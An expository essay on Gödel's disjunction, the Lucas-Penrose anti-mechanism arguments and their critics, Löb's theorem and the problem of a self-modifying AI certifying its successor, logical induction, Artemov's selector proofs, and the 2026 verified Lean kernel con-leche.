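Gödel compared what a formal system can prove with what people can prove by any means. A statement is absolutely provable if an idealized human mind, with unlimited time and memory, could prove it by a convincing argument, whether or not the argument fits an existing formal system. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, assumes that everything absolutely provable is true. A statement is absolutely undecidable if neither it nor its negation is absolutely provable. Absolute undecidability is much stronger than independence from one system. For example, PA cannot prove Con(PA), but Gentzen proved it using methods that go beyond PA.

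The disjunction then follows in four steps:

1. Suppose some machine produces exactly the absolutely provable statements of arithmetic. Its output is the set of theorems of some formal system F.
2. Everything absolutely provable is true, so F is sound and therefore consistent.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, F does not prove Con(F), although Con(F) is true. F does not prove the negation of Con(F) either, because the negation is false.
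4. Since F proves exactly what is absolutely provable, Con(F) is absolutely undecidable.

So either no machine produces exactly what the idealized mind can prove, or there is some arithmetical truth that mind can never prove. Gödel noted that both could be true. The unprovable truth would look ordinary, since Con(F) is equivalent to the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions.

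Gödel also saw what is right in Lucas's argument. Nobody can consistently say of a particular formal system, "I see with mathematical certainty that these axioms are correct, and they contain all the mathematics I can prove." Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, which the system does not prove. But Gödel added that some finite rule might still produce everything we find evident. We could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. He remarked that a mind in this position would mistake its inability to understand itself for inexhaustibility.

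### Why Gödel preferred the first option

Gödel was convinced that the mind is not a machine and that human reason can in principle settle every mathematical question. The second belief implies the first. If every arithmetical truth is absolutely provable, then no machine can produce exactly the absolutely provable statements, because no machine can produce exactly the arithmetical truths.

He was impressed by how easily mathematicians can move to a stronger system. Second-order arithmetic, which deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves Con(PA). Third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets and proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on. A mind that accepts every system in this series can prove more than any one of them. But a single machine could also work through the whole series and print the theorems of each system in turn, so it does not follow that the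 mind can prove more than every machine.

Gödel knew that he had not proved that the mind is not a machine. He thought a proof would have to wait for a solution to the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. The simplest is the sentence "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is not true, and not true if it is. He told the logician Hao Wang that if somebody solved these paradoxes, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine".

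He also thought that both options count against materialism. If no machine matches the mind, he argued, the mind is more than the brain, because the brain appears to be a finite machine. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, objects that this step requires a much stronger claim than the Church-Turing thesis, namely that no physical machine, including a brain, can compute more than a Turing machine can. If instead there are absolutely undecidable statements, Gödel argued, then mathematics is not our own creation, because a creator knows everything about what he creates. That premise seems wrong, since the people who invented chess did not know whether White can always force a win.

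### Penrose's argument of 1989

In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose tried to supply the premise Lucas lacked, that people can tell the machine is consistent. He first argued that mathematicians share one standard of proof. Errors aside, an argument that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who fully understands it. So if mathematicians follow algorithms, these must all amount to a single formal system. Penrose argued that this system could not be too obscure to check, because mathematicians do not accept rules they can't understand. They insist that each step of a proof reduce to something simple and obvious. They could therefore see that the shared system is sound, and hence that its Gödel sentence is true, although the system does not prove it.

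The weak point is the inference from simple steps to a simple system. When mathematicians check a proof, they examine its steps, not the process in their brains that makes a step seem obvious. That process could be a program far too complicated for anyone to survey, even if every step it approves is simple.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concluded more carefully that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this but sees no threat to AI, because we might be using a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. Penrose had already argued in his book that we could see that each axiom is true and each rule valid. Chalmers answers that a program, such as a simulation of a whole brain or a neural network, need not consist of axioms and rules. Some set of axioms and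 rules would give the same results, but the rules might be as complicated as the original program, and nobody could see that they were valid just by looking.

Even when a system is easy to describe, it can be hard to tell whether it is consistent. When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether PA was consistent with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. As with Fermat's last theorem and Q, the answer depended on whether the hypothesis was true. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

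Penrose (1996), in a reply to nine commentators on *Shadows of the Mind*, accepts that a sound algorithm whose soundness we cannot see is logically possible, but finds it far-fetched. He argues that such an algorithm would have to answer questions that even ZFC cannot settle, and that answering them would not have helped our remote ancestors survive. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. This is plausible, but a general capacity to reason would have been just as useful to our ancestors if it was computational, so the point does not support his case.

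### The new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to be able to inspect an algorithm. Penrose was surprised that only Chalmers, of the nine commentators, discussed it in detail. In this argument, "I am F" is short for "the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof accessible to humans". The version below follows Penrose's reply, with the steps separated.

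1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be the system F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. Adding a true statement to a sound system gives another sound system, so F′ is sound.
4. F′ is therefore consistent, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now worked out that if I am F, then G(F′) is true.
6. Since F captures all my methods of proof, F also proves "if I am F, then G(F′)". F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 4.
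7. Therefore I am not F. The same reasoning applies to every formal system.

Lucas had to know that a machine was consistent before he could beat it. In Penrose's later argument, the supposition "I am F" gives me reason to believe that F is consistent, however complicated it is, because I trust my own reasoning.

Chalmers summarizes the argument as supposing that I *know* I am F. On that reading, it would show only that nobody could discover which system they are. Penrose insists that he needs to suppose only that I am F, so the argument, if it works, shows that I am not any such system.

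### The trouble with trusting oneself

Chalmers first thought Penrose's later argument had no obvious flaw. He came to believe, largely through discussions with Daryl McCullough, that the mistake is the apparently harmless assumption that the thinker knows they are sound. He shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the thinker is a machine.

Consider a thinker who can do ordinary arithmetic and can also reason about its own beliefs. Chalmers assumes that whenever it is certain of something, it can be certain that it believes it. He also assumes that it knows this about itself, and knows that it believes what follows from its beliefs by simple logic. Finally, it is certain that its beliefs are consistent. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence G for which the thinker can prove

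G ↔ I do not believe G.

The contradiction arises as follows.

1. If I believed G, I would also believe that I believe G.
2. But from G it follows that I do not believe G, so I would believe that as well, and my beliefs would be inconsistent.
3. My beliefs are consistent, so I do not believe G.
4. That is equivalent to G, so G is true. I have just proved G, so I believe it.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other.

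This is close to the proof of Gödel's second theorem, with belief in place of provability. In Gödel's proof, when the system proves a sentence, it can also prove that it does so, because checking a proof is mechanical. Chalmers instead assumes that the thinker can recognize its own beliefs, so the contradiction arises even for a mind that no machine could match. Penrose therefore cannot attribute his contradiction to the supposition that I am F until he explains how I can trust my own reasoning without contradicting myself.

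Shapiro makes a similar diagnosis in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*. The argument seems to use notions of truth and knowability that apply to every sentence, including sentences about truth and knowability. If so, its premises are inconsistent. Shapiro finds that the usual ways of restricting these notions either make the reasoning invalid or add further assumptions.

Penrose answers by restricting what the thinker asserts to what he calls P-sentences, each of which states that a particular program never halts. He imagines a believer that asserts all the true P-sentences and nothing else. No program could do this, but the idea is not contradictory. The believer can privately reflect that everything it asserts is true. Chalmers's sentence G causes no trouble because it is not a P-sentence, so the believer never asserts it. Penrose says that "sound" in his argument should likewise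 mean only that a system proves no false P-sentences.

The logician Solomon Feferman had already pointed out, in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), that Penrose sometimes uses "sound" for systems that prove nothing false and sometimes only for systems that prove no false P-sentences. For a system that contains PA, the second property is equivalent to consistency. Feferman also corrects several technical slips, and Penrose accepts the corrections. The paper does not make Chalmers's objection and, to Penrose's disappointment, does not discuss the new argument.

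One of those corrections shows why the restriction is a problem for step 3. The system PA + "PA is inconsistent" is consistent if PA is. If we add the true statement that this system is consistent, the enlarged system contradicts itself, because the system contains PA and so its consistency implies that PA is consistent. Adding a truth to a system that is sound only in the narrow sense can therefore make it inconsistent. Step 3 needs soundness in the broad sense, which Penrose gave up to answer Chalmers.

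Step 6 has a similar problem. The statement "if I am F, then G(F′)" is not a P-sentence, because it is partly about what I can prove. If F has to capture only the P-sentences I can prove, it doesn't have to prove this statement. If F also has to capture my conclusions about my own abilities, I must trust those conclusions too, and Chalmers's contradiction may arise again. Penrose would need a restriction that allows his own reasoning but excludes Chalmers's sentence.

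Feferman was on Penrose's side about the mind and thought it extremely implausible that a computational model could capture it, but he wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view.

### Knowing that one is a machine, but not which one

The logician William Reinhardt made this dispute precise in the 1980s by writing down axioms for absolute provability. Koellner uses a version called EAT, which contains the axioms of PA, some uncontroversial principles about truth (for example, that "A or B" is true exactly if A is true or B is true), and four principles about what an idealized knower can prove:

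- The knower can prove every truth of first-order logic.
- If the knower can prove "if A then B" and can prove A, it can prove B.
- Whatever the knower can prove is true.
- If the knower can prove A, it can prove that it can prove A.

The knower can also prove all of these axioms, so it knows that whatever it can prove is true. This looks like the self-trust that Chalmers found contradictory, but EAT avoids the contradiction because "the knower can prove that…" attaches to a sentence, as "not" does, rather than expressing a property of code numbers. Gödel's method therefore can't produce a sentence equivalent to the claim that the knower can't prove it.

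Reinhardt showed that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. He then distinguished three claims that a believer in mechanism might make, and the table lists what is known about each.

| Claim | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the knower can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The knower can prove that some machine does this | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine of which the knower can prove this | No (Reinhardt) |

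The last answer follows much as in Benacerraf's argument. If a knower could prove that it matches machine M, it could also prove that M is consistent, and M would then prove its own consistency.

The middle claim, that a knower can know it is a machine without knowing which one, was the hardest to settle. Reinhardt conjectured that it was consistent with the axioms, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. Benacerraf had suggested in 1967 that a person who is a machine might not be able to find out which, and these results show that the idea is coherent even for a knower with very strong powers.

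Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism had confused two of these claims. They gave a good argument that we cannot prove of any particular machine that we are that machine, and concluded that we are not a machine. EAT's axioms alone cannot establish that conclusion, because the table's first claim is consistent with them.

The axioms assume an extremely powerful knower. It can prove every truth of logic, even though most of them have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants his opponents this assumption on purpose, because if even such a powerful knower might be a machine, its power is no argument against mechanism.

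EAT cannot express Penrose's new argument, which needs a notion of truth that also applies to sentences about truth. Koellner's second paper, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), uses a system called DTK that has such a notion and a similarly unrestricted notion of absolute provability. DTK also proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid in it. DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction, so it leaves open both whether the mind is a machine and whether there are absolutely undecidable statements. Strengthening the principles about provability does not change this, and Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would either.

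DTK is one way of dealing with the paradoxes that Gödel wanted cleared up. It does not yield the proof he expected, but another theory might. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of Penrose's argument. He also constructs a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy produces a sound argument against mechanism, though he finds that argument implausible.

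### Is the disjunction too vague?

Avron does not accept even the disjunction as a mathematical fact. He accepts one version, which he considers trivial: any set of arithmetical statements either differs from the set of truths or has no formal system that proves exactly its members. This follows directly from Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth. Gödel applied it to the set of statements that people can prove, but Avron sees no reason to believe that such a well-defined set exists.

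Gödel and Penrose write about "the human mind" as if all minds were alike in the relevant way. Avron replies that most people could never discover Gödel's proof or even follow it, and that mathematicians disagree about which proofs are valid. From the Greeks to Gauss, almost all mathematicians rejected proofs that treat an infinite collection as a completed whole, but most now accept them. Gödel's disjunction is itself an example, since Gödel thought he had established it and Feferman was not convinced. An idealized mind might not have these disagreements, but anyone who appeals to one has to say which mathematicians' standards it would follow.

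Avron is right that a theorem about sets of statements cannot by itself establish anything about people, but this does not make the disjunction false. The four-step derivation works for any precise meaning of "absolutely provable" on which people can prove only truths and can do elementary arithmetic. Which half of the disjunction is true depends on the meaning chosen. If ZFC is sound and "absolutely provable" means provable in ZFC, then a machine can produce all the absolutely provable statements, and some truths are absolutely undecidable. If it means provable by a mind that can recognize every truth, then no machine can match that mind, and nothing is absolutely undecidable. We can therefore learn little about people from the disjunction until we decide how far to idealize them.

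In *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, Kashtan (2020) quotes Shapiro's remark that no plausible mechanistic thesis is precise enough for the incompleteness theorems to undermine. Kashtan comments that this should hardly comfort mechanists, who want their view to survive because it is right rather than because it is vague.

### Penrose's physics and his view of AI

If people can do mathematics that no computer can, something in the brain must be impossible to compute. Penrose took this to be undiscovered physics. In a 1990 summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, he looks for it in the gap between quantum physics, which describes very small things, and the classical physics of everyday objects. He later developed a model with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff in which consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Penrose and Hameroff defended the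 model against early criticism from the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland. Chalmers observes that anyone who rejects the argument from Gödel has little reason to accept that physics is uncomputable. He adds that the model would not explain consciousness anyway, since it is as hard to see why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience as why computation should. Penrose maintains that he has other good reasons for the physics, but he relies on the argument from Gödel to show that a computer could not do the same job.

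Penrose still holds that machines do not understand. In *Roger Penrose’s singular mind*, an undated profile from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, he doubts that the technological singularity will ever happen and worries more "that people will believe machines actually understand things". He mentions symmetrical chess positions that people judge better than computers do, because people can see in general terms why the game must be a draw. Such examples may expose a weakness in particular programs, but they can't support his claim about all programs. Chess has finitely many positions, so a program could in principle judge every one correctly by looking it up in an enormous table.

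Penrose has apparently not commented in public on the proofs that AI systems found in 2026. In *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a video that the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) posted on 6 November 2026, he explains why he believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics, but the conversation took place in 2024. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, says that Penrose was wrong to think that Gödel's theorem and self-reference put anything out of a computer's reach, and notes that nobody had to build self-reference into today's AI systems to make them work.

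## What can a machine prove about its own reliability?

The contradiction that Chalmers found in trusting oneself has a counterpart in formal systems. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem adds that such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can already prove P.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic, and let S be any sentence in its language. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S. It follows from Gödel's second theorem:

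1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S".
2. Let T* be T with not-S as an extra axiom. Since T* has not-S, it can conclude that T does not prove S.
3. If T* were inconsistent, T would prove S, because assuming not-S would lead to a contradiction. This is elementary, so T* can prove it too. Together with step 2, it lets T* prove that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T* is therefore inconsistent.
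5. So assuming not-S in T does lead to a contradiction, and T proves S.

By Löb's theorem, a program that accepts exactly the theorems of T can accept the sentence "if I prove that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" only if it also proves that 2 + 2 = 5. This is surprising because the sentence looks harmless when we don't expect the program ever to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The general rule "whatever I prove is true" includes a sentence like this for every statement S, so a program that adopted the rule would prove everything.

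The problem arises when a system refers to itself, as in "whatever I prove is true". If Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound, we can safely add the rule "whatever PA proves is true" to it. This creates a stronger system, but the rule covers only PA's proofs, not the additional ones the new system can produce.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which many models in game theory and computer science use. These logics become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. Koellner's system EAT avoided this inconsistency because it could not express such sentences. The paper proposes two new logics that can express them and still avoid Löb's result.

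### Adding consistency again and again

Let PA₀ be Peano arithmetic, let PA₁ be PA₀ with the axiom Con(PA₀), let PA₂ be PA₁ with the axiom Con(PA₁), and so on. If PA₀ is sound, so are all of these systems. Combining them gives PA_ω, where ω is the first ordinal after the finite numbers. PA_ω proves Con(PAₙ) for every finite n, but it does not prove Con(PA_ω). We can add that as an axiom too, which gives PA_(ω+1), and continue.

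Turing studied such sequences in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939 as "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals". A machine cannot handle an infinite ordinal directly, so it needs a program that lists the earlier systems. Many different programs can describe the same stage, and Turing found that the choice of program greatly affects what the resulting system can prove. For any true statement that a single checkable counterexample would refute, some program for stage ω + 1 gives a system that proves it.

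The proof uses a trick, which we can illustrate with Fermat's last theorem. Write a program that lists PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, checking possible counterexamples to the theorem as it goes. Let U be the combination of all the systems it lists, and let U⁺ be U with the axiom Con(U). If the program ever finds a counterexample, it adds U⁺ itself to the list. (A program can refer to its own text, so this is possible.)

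If there were a counterexample, U would contain U⁺ and therefore prove its own consistency, so U would be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in U⁺, which has the axiom that U is consistent, so U⁺ proves that there is no counterexample.

This would not have helped anyone discover that Fermat's last theorem is true. To know that U is just PA_ω, we have to know that the program never finds a counterexample, which is the theorem itself. Turing made this point with the same example.

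In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved a much stronger result by adding a stronger axiom at each stage. For each formula φ, this axiom states that if the system proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, then every number satisfies φ. He showed that every true sentence of arithmetic can be proved in some system reached this way.

No machine can choose the right extensions. Suppose a program picked only sound systems, and every arithmetical truth was a theorem of one of them. Another program could then print the theorems of all the chosen systems, and its output would be exactly the truths of arithmetic, which no machine can produce. Turing distinguished between ingenuity and intuition. Finding proofs within a system takes ingenuity, which a machine could replace with a long enough search, but recognizing that a program describes an ordinal takes intuition. Lucas could use Feferman's theorem against mechanism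 only if he could show that people's intuition about which programs describe ordinals is always reliable, and deciding this is even harder than the halting problem.

### Approving a successor

An AI system that can rewrite itself has a similar difficulty, at least if it relies on proofs. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action will achieve its goal. The agent must decide whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

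The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one. As MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains, an agent that could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. It has to reason in general terms:

1. The successor will perform an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves the goal.
2. If T proves that an action achieves the goal, then it does.
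3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's program. Step 2 is harder because, by Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that action b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal" only when T already proves that b achieves the goal. The agent therefore cannot approve the successor without first proving that each of the successor's possible actions would succeed. For the same reason, it cannot approve an exact copy of itself, even though it already acts on the same reasoning as the copy.

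The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, provided that T proves the weaker system sound. But then each generation uses a weaker system than the last. With ten systems, each of which proves the one below it sound, an agent that starts with the strongest can have at most nine generations of successors.

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes ways around this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength. Weaver himself suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to decide whether to trust particular conclusions, which is an easier problem. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its program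 it may rewrite.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky argues that an agent has reason to insist on proof because the danger of a catastrophic error should not accumulate with every modification. If a test wrongly approves one modification in a thousand, an agent that modifies itself a thousand times has a 63% chance of at least one such error. Proofs from true axioms have no error rate of this kind. One commenter objected that there are countless possible designs for AI and that this one was unlikely to be relevant. Yudkowsky compared the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. This description is far from a working chess program, but someone who cannot give it does not understand the problem.

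The comparison supports studying the problem, but the commenter's doubt about relevance looks justified so far. LLM developers rely largely on tests to decide whether to train and release a new model, and no LLM has to prove its successor sound. MIRI also thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats Löb's theorem as forbidding full certification of a successor, and aims only for approximate trust over a limited period. This reading of the theorem is too strong as a general claim, because Löb's theorem limits only what a system can prove about itself or about systems at least as strong. Someone who accepts stronger axioms could certify the successor.

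### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent could also settle for being very confident that its successor reasons well. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how to be uncertain about mathematics, because it requires a reasoner to be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities as a slow search finds new proofs.

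"Logical Induction" treats each probability that an algorithm assigns to a logical sentence as a price. A share in the sentence S pays $1 if S is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits from these prices. If its probabilities kept missing some simple pattern, a trader could exploit the pattern.

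A logical inductor based on PA learns to trust PA for any finite length of proof. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is unimpressive alone, because a program could achieve it by assuming that every system is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent systems. If an efficient program lists such systems, the inductor learns in time to expect them to be inconsistent, even when the shortest contradiction is very long.

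A logical inductor's probability for Con(PA) itself never approaches 1 or 0. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on shares in Con(PA) when the price falls below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, buying at least one share each time. PA never refutes Con(PA), so as far as anyone can prove in PA, every share may be worth $1. If the price approached 0, the trader could collect any number of these shares for less than $1 in total, which a logical inductor does not allow. Similar bets against Con(PA) prevent the price from approaching 1.

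This may be enough for practical purposes, since a machine that runs for a limited time can only write proofs of limited length. Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones, without the usual paradoxes. But these results only describe behavior in the long run. We could replace a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 with zeros and it would still count as a logical inductor. The theory therefore offers little assurance to an agent that has to approve a successor on a particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it does not make decisions.

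More recent work also considers how agents make decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) will keep their properties over time.

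### Does PA prove its own consistency after all?

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that logicians have misread Gödel's second theorem for nearly a century. He accepts that PA does not prove Con(PA). But he denies that Con(PA) expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency, which was an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation D, that D does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov proves such a series with what he calls a selector proof. It has two parts:

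- a program, the selector, that takes any D and constructs a proof in PA that D is not a derivation of 0 = 1;
- a single proof in PA that the program always succeeds.

Any derivation in PA_ω, for example, uses finitely many axioms, so it is also a derivation in PAₙ for some n. Con(PAₙ) is an axiom of PA_ω, so PA_ω can prove that this derivation does not end in 0 = 1. It can also prove that this method works for every derivation, although it does not prove Con(PA_ω).

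PA has no such axioms about itself, so its selector has to do more. The natural argument is that every line of a derivation is true and 0 = 1 is not. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of logical complexity. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, uses these partial definitions to give a selector proof for PA. The selector finds the most complex formula in D, chooses a definition of truth that covers it, and proves line by line that the formulas in D are true. Since 0 = 1 is false by the same definition, D does not end in 0 = 1.

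PA therefore proves "for every D, PA proves that D is not a derivation of 0 = 1". Con(PA) is the same sentence without the words "PA proves that". To derive Con(PA) from the first sentence, PA would also have to prove that what it proves about each D is true, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove this in general.

Artemov thinks we should not want to remove them. PA's axioms also hold in non-standard models, which contain extra "infinite" elements besides the ordinary numbers. In some of these models Con(PA) is false, because an extra element meets PA's definition of a code for a proof of 0 = 1, even though it does not correspond to any derivation that somebody could write down. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is a stronger condition than consistency. But we normally use "for every number" in PA to state facts about the ordinary numbers, and the same objection would apply to every general statement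 that is true but unprovable in PA.

A more serious objection is that a selector is easy to construct. Consider a program that checks whether D is a derivation of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the program prints the calculation that shows this. If it is, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, so the program uses D to construct a proof that D is not a derivation of 0 = 1. PA can prove that this program always succeeds. An inconsistent system could have a selector proof of the same kind, so having one isn't evidence of consistency.

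Artemov discusses this example and excludes it by requiring that the selector come from a genuine informal proof of consistency. He argues that logicians already make such judgements when they refuse to count Rosser's modified statement as a statement of consistency. This is fair, but it means that the reason to believe PA is consistent has to come from the informal proof. That proof is the familiar argument that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, applied to one derivation at a time. Formalizing it in PA shows that it needs no assumptions beyond PA's own, but this would not reassure anyone who doubted those assumptions.

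Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed that PA has no selector proof of consistency for any system that includes PA and Con(PA). Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) calls this a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme, but also finds infinitely many sound extensions of PA whose consistency PA can prove by selector proof.

Artemov claims that his result undercuts the Lucas-Penrose argument because selector proofs let a machine establish its own consistency. But the PA machine still does not prove Con(PA), and a defender of Lucas needs nothing more for that machine. Lucas's argument fails instead because he cannot tell in general which machines are consistent, and selector proofs do not change that.

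Dan Willard found systems that can prove a single sentence stating their own consistency. They are too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. A typical one can state that x times y is z, but it cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Gödel's argument requires a system to show that the codes of certain long formulas exist, and without multiplication these systems cannot build large enough numbers. Willard also had to choose carefully which kind of proof the consistency statement covers. The statement is an axiom, constructed by self-reference, so the system's proof of it is one line long. The reason to believe it comes from Willard's own argument, which uses mathematics from outside the system.

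### A checker with a proof of its own

The reliability of proof-checking software became an urgent practical question in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with the help of AI, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the supposed disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small part that does the final checking. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it.

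Lean users can recheck proofs with independently written kernels, on the theory that two programs are unlikely to share a mistake. In this case, an older version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, had also accepted the false proof, but because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had copied the official kernel's mistake. Mario Carneiro was developing lean4lean together with a proof of its correctness, but the proof did not yet cover the part with the bug. In an earlier paper, *Lean4Lean* (2024), he had warned that people will always make mistakes in both theory and programming, so developers need a process that prevents or corrects them.

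Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, first tried to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that he explained the idea to Claude on 30 July and improved the program for several weeks. The checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but he abandoned it because the extra proofs made it too slow.

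His next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it could ever accept. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets Lean's language in set theory, following Carneiro's model. Types become sets, and the objects of a type become members of its set. A statement also becomes a set, whose members stand for its proofs, so a contradiction becomes the empty set. The theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, this interpretation works for the whole collection. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of a contradiction, because the proof would have to be a member of the empty set.

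Because con-leche does not have to justify each step as it runs, it is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using fewer instructions than the official kernel. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that con-leche accepted the proof in November.

The theorem is about con-leche's Lean code, so a bug in the software that compiles and runs it could still cause a wrong answer. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking method. The same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions. The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a false proof, though other kernels can recheck it. No kernel can determine whether a formal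 statement means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI.

The theorem also assumes that the set theory used in the model is consistent. If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove this assumption, because doing so would prove its own consistency. It can prove the consistency of weaker systems, just as PA₁ proves Con(PA). *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that even a limited part of Lean's logic proves the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice.

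Lean's full logic is stronger than ZFC. It is known to be consistent exactly if ZFC remains consistent when we add infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from below by the usual ways of building bigger sets. Building on this result, Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino (2026) prove in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that the same statements about numbers and sets of numbers are provable in Lean and in this extension of ZFC.

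Users of con-leche therefore have to trust axioms that go beyond ordinary mathematics, but they no longer have to trust that the checker's logic was written without mistakes. This is a good exchange, because mathematicians have studied inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, while people and AI systems found several bugs in Lean's checkers in the summer of 2026 alone.

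## Which limits on finding proofs matter in practice?

A verified checker such as con-leche can confirm a proof only after somebody has found one. The search may fail because the axioms neither prove nor refute the statement, because every proof is too long to write down, or because a short proof exists but is too hard to find. Gödel's incompleteness theorems guarantee that some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, but for most mathematics the length of proofs and the difficulty of finding them matter more.

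### Statements that the usual axioms leave open

Gödel constructed his sentence specifically to be independent, and Bischoff writes that Gödel's colleagues at first hoped it was an oddity without practical consequences. That hope ended with the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot refute this claim, as Gödel showed in 1938, or prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963.

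Two stronger axioms settle the continuum hypothesis in opposite ways. Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which admits only sets that can be defined step by step from earlier ones, proves it. Martin's maximum, which roughly requires the universe of sets to be as rich as possible, refutes it and implies that exactly one infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The inaccessible cardinals that Lean's logic assumes don't settle it. Set theorists do not agree on which axioms to accept.

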